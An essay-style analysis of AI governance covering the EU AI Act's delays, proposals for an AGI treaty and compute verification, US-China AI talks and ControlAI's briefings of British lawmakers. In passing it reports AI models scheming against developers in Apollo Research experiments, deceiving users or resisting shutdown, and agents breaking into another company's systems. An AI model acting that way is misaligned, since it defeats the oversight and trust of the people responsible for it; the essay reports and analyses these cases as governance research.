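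In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that range. A 64-fold increase from 16 hours would mean tasks of 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. METR would need many more long tasks, and people to time on them, to check that projection. The trend might also slow before models reach that length, or speed up if AI begins to do more of the research.

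A longer time horizon also does not make a rule obsolete. An employer who uses AI to reject applicants can keep records of its decisions whether the model can work alone for three minutes or three days. The 2021 draft ran into trouble because it assumed that each system had an intended use, and general-purpose models did not fit that assumption. A program that only ranked applicants would still have fit it after a 60-fold improvement. Legislators who want to know whether a proposed law will last need to examine its assumptions as well as the speed of the technology.

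### What legislators gained from delay

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A slow legislative process for AI therefore sometimes has an advantage, because it gives lawmakers time to learn.

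The Act's history gives some support to this. Reuel and Undheim point out that legislators could add rules for general-purpose models only because they were still negotiating. If they had adopted the 2021 draft within a year, the new law would have had no such rules when ChatGPT appeared. But they could have amended it, as they did in eight months in 2026. Waiting is therefore less of an advantage than it first seems, provided that a legislature is willing to reopen its laws.

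DeFranco and Biersmith argue more generally that science has to come before law. They recall that some people thought the speed of early trains might cause mental unrest, which led to proposals for six-foot walls beside the tracks. Waiting showed that the walls were unnecessary. But waiting was a poor policy for railway workers, who in Ogburn's account went without compensation for about half a century after the need arose.

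The postponement of the high-risk duties also gave companies more time to act on the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, only 75 days before the duties for uses such as hiring were originally due to begin, which would have left companies that sell hiring software little time to act on them. The duties for regulated products were due a year later, in August 2027, but it was not always obvious which systems counted as high-risk. For example, software that saves fuel in a household gas appliance can count as a safety component because its failure might produce carbon monoxide, according to Mondaq. A manufacturer who had not expected this now has until August 2028 to redesign and document the product.

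The guidelines also show how officials can adapt a law without rewriting it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft treats several AI agents working together for a high-risk purpose as a single system. A company could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems by splitting a hiring program into parts that each looked harmless. Officials did not foresee such agents when they proposed the law in 2021, but its rules about purpose can still cover them.

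Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a commentary by a Norwegian member of JTC 21, calls the delay of the high-risk rules a gift to companies that use it to prepare, and warns that the standards cannot rescue a system already built irresponsibly. But job applicants rejected by a high-risk system before December 2027 will not have the protection of those rules. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so a later date exempts more of them.

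## Must politicians understand AGI before they negotiate? The debate since 2022

Late in 2023 an anonymous participant in an online survey wrote that politicians "should be rapidly educated about AGI", because they will decide on treaties and standards. Until then, the participant argued, companies and armed forces would keep developing and deploying the technology "without restraint", and AI would outrun any effective system of governance. The Millennium Project, which ran the survey, published the reply in April 2024. The reply combines the two claims that people often make about politicians and AGI into one argument with four premises:

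1. Politicians will decide on treaties and standards for AGI.
2. They need to understand AGI to decide well.
3. Somebody can teach them in time.
4. Once they understand AGI, they will restrain the companies and armed forces that are building it.

The participant only implied the last premise, but without it the lessons would make no difference. The first premise is true of treaties, which only governments can conclude, but less true of standards, since expert committees write them. The other premises are harder to judge.

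### The survey behind the argument

*International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) covers the first phase of a study by the Millennium Project, headed by the American futurist Jerome Glenn. His team sought answers to 22 questions from 55 experts and "thought leaders" in North America, Europe, Russia and China. The team interviewed some of them, received written answers from others and took the views of the rest from statements online, so not everyone named in the study answered its questions. Some questions presupposed a treaty, such as "What enforcement powers will be needed to make a UN Convention on AGI effective?" The experts disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, thought superhuman AI might be just a few years away, while Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard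 textbook, expected AGI to take perhaps two decades or more.

The second phase ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. It used the Real-Time Delphi method, in which participants read one another's comments online and can revise their answers until the deadline. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. Participants included futurists and diplomats as well as AI specialists. Among other things, they rated five models of global governance.

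| Model of governance | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 30% | 19% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to existing agencies for telecommunications, trade and development | 47% | 29% | 25% | 184 |
| AGI that emerges from the work of many developers and that no one owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
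| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

The survey's questions were loosely worded. One began "How effective would it be to create two divisions in a UN AI Agency", without specifying what the agency should achieve. Even a random sample of this size would give each percentage a margin of error of about seven points, and this sample was not random because the participants volunteered. They rated AGI that nobody owns almost as highly as a UN agency to control it. If people interested enough in AGI to join such a survey could not agree on how to govern it, teaching politicians about AGI may not lead them to agree either.

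Another participant went further and wrote that nobody can regulate AI effectively "until we understand how it works and its emergent capabilities". By that standard, no government could regulate AI today, because even its developers do not fully understand it. The premise that politicians must first understand AI is useful only if it requires less understanding than this.

### Ten or twenty years for a treaty

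One argument for haste is that treaties take a long time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper from soon after ChatGPT's release, Jerome Glenn wrote that it might take "ten, twenty, or more years" to create and ratify an AGI treaty and set up a system to enforce it. He noted that some experts thought AGI was possible within the same ten to twenty years.

Past treaties have taken very different amounts of time. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated on and off for nine years before their governments signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The landmine treaty took little more than a year because its supporters went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. An AGI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the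 leading developers, so Glenn's figures are plausible.

If he is right, politicians do not have time to finish learning about AGI before they negotiate. Two years of lessons before ten years of talks would delay an agreement by two years, which they could avoid by learning during the talks. Forecasts of the time left until AGI have also become shorter. In a January essay, Glenn (2026) cited Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying that AGI could be three to five years away. On that forecast, a ten-year process would finish too late even if it began at once, however well informed the negotiators were. Glenn still wanted to "educate world leaders", but he also wanted the UN General Assembly to hold a session on AGI soon.

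### A panel for former presidents of the General Assembly

Glenn's work reached the UN through the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, which asked him to form and chair a panel on AGI. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists Bengio, Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn among the panel's members.

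The panel released its findings on 28 May 2025. It recommended a special session of the Assembly and a global observatory to track AGI research and warn governments. It also wanted an international system to certify AGI as safe, a study of whether to create a UN agency, and a framework convention. The convention would set shared goals first and add rules later, so states could join before settling the technical details.

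Former presidents can recommend a special session but cannot call one, which takes a request from the Security Council or a majority of UN members. When Glenn briefed the former presidents' council again a year later, his slides, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), still listed the session under "For Discussion". They also distinguished "early AGI", which only has to match people at a range of cognitive tasks and which some people think already exists, from "mid AGI", which can rewrite its own code. The Millennium Project's 2024 definition required any AGI to be able to rewrite its own code, so a diplomat who learned that definition would have had to learn a different one two years later.

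The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has supported much of this work and helped pay for the first phase of Glenn's study. Tallinn co-founded the institute, and another panel member, José Villalobos, leads its work on a draft treaty. A minister who hears similar advice from several of these people should not count each as a fully independent opinion, though these links do not make the panel's advice wrong.

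### Who gives governments the same facts

Two larger groups of scientists try to give governments a common understanding of AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Bengio chairs the report, which doesn't recommend policies. Outside reviewers and advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts. The group published an interim version in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two short updates between the full editions.

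The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They will serve for three years and publish a report each year. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the secretary-general presented Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as the panel's leaders and said it would help close the "AI knowledge gap".

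The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting where scientists agree and disagree. The report covers seven areas (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). According to the United Nations' summary (2026), it warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The first full report is due in 2027.

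Such a panel is most useful to countries without their own AI institute. UN Geneva (2025) cites a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main recent international initiatives on governing AI, and that only seven belonged to all of them. Delegates from all UN members will be able to use the panel's work at the UN's next *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Delegates discuss AI governance at the dialogue but do not negotiate treaties there.

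The panel may also tell politicians less about AGI than Glenn hoped. In his slides of May 2026, he quotes Bengio as saying that the panel has no working group on AGI, although one group studies AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. According to the quotation, most members worried much more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and both academics and members with ties to industry resisted discussing more hypothetical dangers, such as people losing control of AI. The quotation is second-hand and predates the published findings. If it is accurate, the panel is doing its job by reflecting a real disagreement among scientists, and politicians who read its work should not expect a settled view of AGI.

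### What one draft treaty would ask of a negotiator

A draft treaty makes it easier to see how much politicians would need to understand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of superintelligence and create an international agency to check compliance. MIRI's staff admit that they are not experts in international law and that the numbers in the draft are guesses.

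| Provision in the draft | What a negotiator would need to understand |
|---|---|
| A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and advance reporting of those above 10²² | How computation relates to a model's abilities, and how quickly better methods change that relation |
| Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be at a declared site within 120 days | How many chips are already in unknown places, and what a smaller cluster can do |
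| Inspectors track new chips from the factory | Which plants make the processors and their memory, and whether a country could build a hidden supply chain |
| Continuous checks on how declared chips are used | How training differs from ordinary use, and whether an operator could disguise it |
| Limits on research into better training methods and chips | What counts as an improvement, and who could do the work unnoticed |
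| Inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year per country | What an operator could delete or remove in a day, and which secrets inspectors might see |

The limit of 16 chips shows why a negotiator might want some arithmetic. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, so a small cluster is a poor way to break the ban. But they would reach 10²², the level at which the owner should report a run, in about 18 days. The draft does not put such clusters under monitoring, so inspectors might never learn of an unreported run.

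The training limits also weaken over time. In a paper on a similar proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls 100-fold in a little over four years:

3^4.2 ≈ 100

A run of 10²² operations could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of improvement. MIRI's draft therefore lets the agency's head lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which a majority of the agency's Executive Council must approve the change. States would not have to renegotiate the treaty each time the limits changed,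 which removes one common objection to writing numerical limits into it.

The draft also restricts research, because otherwise better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers. Inspectors would find this restriction the hardest to check, because researchers can develop ideas anywhere, without the building and electricity that a data centre needs. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal most violations. That may be true of large projects, but it is much less certain for a few people in a country that protects them.

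Checking how chips are used is more of an engineering problem. During training, many chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a small group can usually answer a request to a finished model with little traffic to other chips. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would slow training much more than ordinary use. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results.

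Plans differ on whether hardware alone could verify compliance. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, because remote methods are immature. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) relies more on chips that report their own computation to an international agency. A negotiator would need engineers to explain which methods work today, and enough knowledge to ask how an operator might defeat those methods.

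The inspection clause raises questions that engineers cannot answer. Its limit of 20 inspections a year in each country is the same number that the United States wanted in the Soviet Union in 1961, which the Soviets refused. In the web draft, a majority of a 15-member council would have to approve each inspection, and no country would have a veto. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would initially be the council's only members, so each could presumably block an inspection of itself. The web draft also allows states to attack another country's AI facilities as a last resort. Anyone who signed it would have to decide how much evidence could justify such an attack.

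Very little of this depends on a definition of AGI. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition. To avoid this problem, the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. So the claim that politicians need to understand AGI is too broad. At least some people in each delegation would need to understand chips, training and ways to cheat well, and the minister in charge would need to know enough to tell when those advisers were guessing.

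### Starting before the details are settled

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in March 2026 that governments can start negotiating before they know the exact rules. He thinks countries with a clear, shared goal can work out the rest during the talks. They would have to decide which chips to track, how to measure dangerous abilities and which states must join first, but many treaties let members update technical rules after signing.

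His example of a failure is the pandemic treaty. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 that they urgently needed one, but they had no common idea of what it should do, and in his account it ended up with almost no real commitments. By contrast, governments and the public broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Governments dealt with testing, the spread of weapons and the number of missiles in separate treaties over several decades.

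Manheim is right that unresolved technical questions are a poor reason to refuse talks. When Eisenhower made agreement among experts a condition for a test ban, he gave opponents a reason to object whenever new data appeared. But Manheim's nuclear history shows that a common goal is not enough. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both proposed to eliminate atomic bombs, then failed to agree on who should give up what first.

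Leaders would still need some understanding of AGI under his argument. They would have to accept that superintelligence endangers every country and that inspectors could enforce a ban, and he largely asks them to trust experts on both points. Experts disagree about the danger, as the UN panel's internal dispute suggests. Politicians can leave the details of chip monitoring to the negotiators, but they need some basis for deciding which experts to believe about the danger.

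That decision is difficult because of the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early and waiting for proof. Scher and colleagues want governments to act early. They argue that once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. They accept that a halt, which might last decades, would sacrifice useful technology, be very expensive for industry and give governments powers that some might abuse.

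They also describe a slower route that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds restrictions later. This is easier to defend to someone who doubts the danger, because counting chips and exchanging information would waste little if the sceptics were right, whereas a long halt would be a very expensive mistake. Negotiators would also have an inventory of chips ready if the sceptics turned out to be wrong.

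### Is AGI too vague or too far off?

Some critics think politicians should not spend much time on AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a meeting at the US Capitol, describes several versions of this view. Some people think the concept of AGI is too incoherent to guide policy, and even Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not a super useful term". Others see AI as a "normal technology" that, like electricity, would take decades to spread through the economy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated in December 2024 that AGI was perhaps ten or twenty years away.

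The objection that AGI is far away is weak if Glenn is right about how long treaties take, since even Marcus's estimate would leave little or no time to spare. The objection that the term is vague is stronger. Speakers at the Capitol meeting offered very different definitions, such as unlimited numbers of programmers, "deception machines" that confuse governments, and a system that can "automate the process of automation". Hearing all three could have left a politician more confused.

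The participants stopped relying on the term "AGI" and preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of AI research, work alone for long periods or influence military decisions. Governments could write rules about these abilities without agreeing on what general intelligence is, much as diplomats in Geneva defined autonomous weapons by what they do. Someone would still have to design reliable tests of these abilities.

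The Federation of American Scientists held the meeting on 18 September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for it, and published a summary in January 2026. About 80 people attended, including two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Foster is a physicist and Lieu has a degree in computer science, so they needed teaching less than most of their colleagues. Speakers' remarks were not for attribution, so the summary does not show what either man learned or whether he changed his mind.

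Participants thought the US government was unprepared for more capable systems, but they emphasized building expertise in its agencies more than teaching individual politicians. The federation's list of options includes government testing of models, war games about AI accidents, and an office modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center to combine information from different agencies. Participants called such preparations "no-regrets" steps because they would be useful whether AGI came in five years or fifty. They would also give politicians experts to consult in an emergency.

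### Would understanding lead to restraint?

Scher and colleagues state most clearly the premise that understanding leads to restraint. In their view, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough as of mid-2025 to halt AI development, but leaders would act if they understood how extreme the risks were.

Their own paper contains some of the best evidence against this. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Altman once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and indicated that he joined the race because others would build superintelligence without him. All three know far more about AI than most politicians do, yet they went on building it. Glenn describes how this can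 happen when each company believes it is more responsible than its rivals and concludes that it has a duty to get there first.

Politicians are in a better position than these executives, because a government can require every company in the country to stop at once, whereas a chief executive who stops may lose to a competitor. Participants at the Capitol meeting thought that competition among companies was driving the race more than national strategy was, and noted that China was concentrating on spreading AI through existing industries more than on AGI. If they were right, the US government could slow part of the race by domestic law. But a president who learns how powerful AGI might be could just as easily decide that the country must have it first, and a briefing cannot control which conclusion the president draws.

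AI company executives have also begun teaching politicians about AGI. On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they warned of a risk to everyone. The council's permanent members include the United States and China, whose agreement any treaty on AGI would need. Both men know the systems well, but they are helping create the danger they described, and their companies have an interest in what governments do next.

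The United States and China have begun talks on AI without agreeing on what AGI is. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

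The US and Chinese governments could not settle on a name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" when asked about the difference. Evidently the two governments can hold talks without a shared definition, although a treaty would need one.

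The results so far are modest. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had scheduled the next round for November 2026. InfoCom noted in September that the incident channel had no starting date, and that the two sides had not said which incidents it would cover or what information they would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested that this might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He said that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

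McGuire also thought the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. The negotiations would then produce the understanding that the usual argument requires beforehand. The experts' technical talks in Geneva in 1958 offer some support, since they persuaded several suspicious Western delegates that the Soviet side wanted a network that worked.

The incident channel would require practical knowledge. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical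 or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Staff could handle most such reports without involving a president. But Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. They would then have to judge whether it was an accident or an attack, using whatever understanding of AI they already had.

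## Briefing parliamentarians on superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

The survey participant who wanted politicians "rapidly educated about AGI" assumed that somebody could do it in time. The best-documented attempt is the British campaign of ControlAI, a non-profit that believes nobody could control superintelligence and so wants governments to prohibit it. Since late 2024 its staff have met well over a hundred parliamentarians and asked them to sign a statement. They have published detailed accounts of their methods, so we can compare what legislators heard with what some of them later said in Parliament.

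### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez, an economist, leads ControlAI's work in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that ControlAI had no contacts there when it started in September 2024. She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. Cold emails reached more people, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. When nobody replied, she kept writing.

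Two staff members usually attend a briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. They explain the risk, ask the parliamentarian to sign the campaign's statement, and ask which colleagues might be interested. Later they advise supporters on speeches, questions and amendments.

The statement's signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they do not call for a ban.

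By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Members of the House of Commons accounted for 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took a greater risk. The number of signatures then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and recruitment became easier.

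By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The figures come from lgonza, who co-wrote an evaluation of the campaign. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff without already supporting the campaign later signed, up from one in three a year earlier. The pitch may have improved, or politicians may have felt safer signing once dozens of colleagues had done so.

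The evaluation covers just over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of those would give only about 80 signatures. About 45 people therefore seem to have signed by email or before their meeting began, which would mean the briefing did not persuade them.

### What a briefing says

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, leticiagarcia (2025) describes handing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk with its list of signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then explaining what worries the signatories. She does not open by claiming that AI could cause extinction, because a listener has little reason to believe a stranger who says so.

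The main technical lesson is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that a model's behaviour comes from training. She quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. She cites experiments by Apollo Research, in which models schemed against their developers' intentions, as evidence of what can go wrong.

She also compares AI with other dangerous industries. An engineer must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load before the public may use it, and she argues that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe too. No AI developer can yet give that kind of assurance, so applying the bridge rule strictly would stop the release of leading models. ControlAI might welcome that, but a legislator who accepts the comparison should know about this consequence. In a YouGov poll for the campaign, 87% of respondents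 wanted developers to prove safety before release, but that figure doesn't measure how many knew that no developer can yet do so.

In 2025 the campaign's proposals included a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The campaign also wanted hardware tracking and customer checks at cloud companies capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 250 of the leading chips from 2023 would reach that speed in training.

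Leticiagarcia estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Parliamentarians were most surprised that models can deceive users or resist shutdown without an engineer programming them to do so. Others thought that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, and one expected a company's board to stop any unacceptable project.

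A short lesson can correct mistakes like these. The mistake about programming matters for legislation, because a law that punished whoever programmed a harmful behaviour might apply to nobody. But these are a campaigner's impressions, and she did not test what people knew before or after a meeting.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. The transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026) shows that other speakers also used the campaign's material. Lady Foster explained that developers grow AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3% figure.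 Lady Ritchie credited ControlAI's advisers with her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight".

The peers had evidently drawn on the talking points, and they did the same with material from other groups. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, had sent a briefing that urged a wider view of AI safety, covering financial, social and mental health harms. Lady Browning quoted it at length, and Lord Clement-Jones adopted its definition of safety. Repeating phrases from a briefing does not show how well a peer understood it, since the peer may simply have found them useful.

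Some speakers had other worries. Lady Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and talked about power cuts that could disable the systems Britain relies on. Lady Kidron thought that Britain would lose control by depending on American suppliers, long before any dramatic accident.

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, opened a debate on an international moratorium on 29 January. The ten peers who spoke before the minister were about evenly split on the idea, according to the record published by Parallel Parliament (2026). Hunt pointed out that governments had reached agreements on nuclear arms in the 1980s and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Lady Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, concluded after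 talking to people at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that nobody could enforce one. He preferred to consult on rules for AGI and to consider giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models.

Some of the arguments rested on doubtful facts. Clement-Jones, who favours international limits, told the House that every country signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years. The protocol entered into force that quickly, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. Lord Markham, who opposed a one-sided moratorium, said that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide, so that even al-Qaeda might build it. A finished model is easy to copy and hide, but training a leading one takes a data centre, which is hard to conceal. Three weeks earlier, Goldsmith had described chips and data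 centres as choke points that governments could monitor.

The feasibility of a moratorium depends heavily on whether Markham or Goldsmith is right. The peers did not have time to work this out, because speeches had an advisory limit of four minutes.

Ministers gave much the same answer in both debates, that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. When Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass", the minister, Lord Leong, replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

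### The amendment, the bill and the Canadian hearings

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has been the campaign's most active supporter in the Commons. In December 2025 he argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that the government should make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. On 18 March 2026 he and a cross-party group proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

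Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. That summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel asked the Lords to take it forward in the autumn, which suggests the Commons had not adopted it. The power would be useful against a system running in Britain, but a British minister could not use it to switch off a copy of the same model in an American data centre.

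On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a broader bill drafted by ControlAI. The stated purposes of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* are to prevent superintelligence in Britain and to monitor development. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that the bill would restrict precursors, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

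That definition avoids any comparison with human intelligence. But a prosecutor could hardly prove that an unfinished system had such an ability, so the controls on precursors would probably matter more than the ban.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers the British bill and its American counterpart. The British one is a private member's bill with little chance of becoming law. Members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The government refused to back the bill but said it was "exploring" targeted action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

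This was a small change from the government's earlier position. In a December 2025 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan had already said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July 2026 a minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the AI minister a seat at Cabinet that summer. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, and Sobel used the incident to argue for his bill. The incident may have done as much as the briefings to make ministers consider new measures.

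ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), writes that this work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. He and a colleague testified, as did people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, both of which also want limits on advanced AI. A committee that heard mainly from these witnesses would have heard mostly one side of the debate. By May 2026 ControlAI had started a Canadian campaign for a ban, but neither Andrea nor lgonza mentions a Canadian bill.

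### How well does the campaign work?

Lgonza and a co-author wrote the fullest evaluation of ControlAI's campaign. They compared it with eight others in Britain and called it among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose these ties and invite criticism.

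Each yearly rate below is a campaign's number of signatories divided by its length, based on their figures for four of the campaigns.

| Campaign | Signatories | Length | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 1–2 |
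| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, ControlAI recruited about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Lgonza also counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, so even 35 a year is slightly too high.

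ControlAI's progress is still impressive, because hardly any legislator had taken a public position on superintelligence in 2024, whereas Europe and the climate were familiar subjects with large movements behind them. The Big Ask's supporters also signed only an early day motion, a formal motion that MPs can support at almost no risk to themselves. But the Big Ask's campaigners won the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the EU referendum, while ControlAI has not yet changed a law. The evaluation nevertheless recommends more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, although the speed of collecting signatures is weak evidence for that conclusion.

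Even a faster campaign would not prove that briefings change minds, because there is no control group. Some supporters cared about the subject long before ControlAI existed. Fairfax first spoke about AI in the Lords in his twenties, and Clement-Jones has co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. Both would probably have spoken up without a briefing. According to Andrea, ControlAI approached all British lawmakers, and fewer than one in ten has signed. The 48.5% covers only people willing to spend 45 minutes on the subject, and the share would almost certainly be lower among the rest.

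The campaign could have tested its effect cheaply by choosing at random which MPs to contact first, as the researchers did with Brazilian mayors, and comparing those MPs' speeches and questions with those of MPs not yet contacted. It could also have measured what people learned by asking them a few factual questions before each meeting and again some months later.

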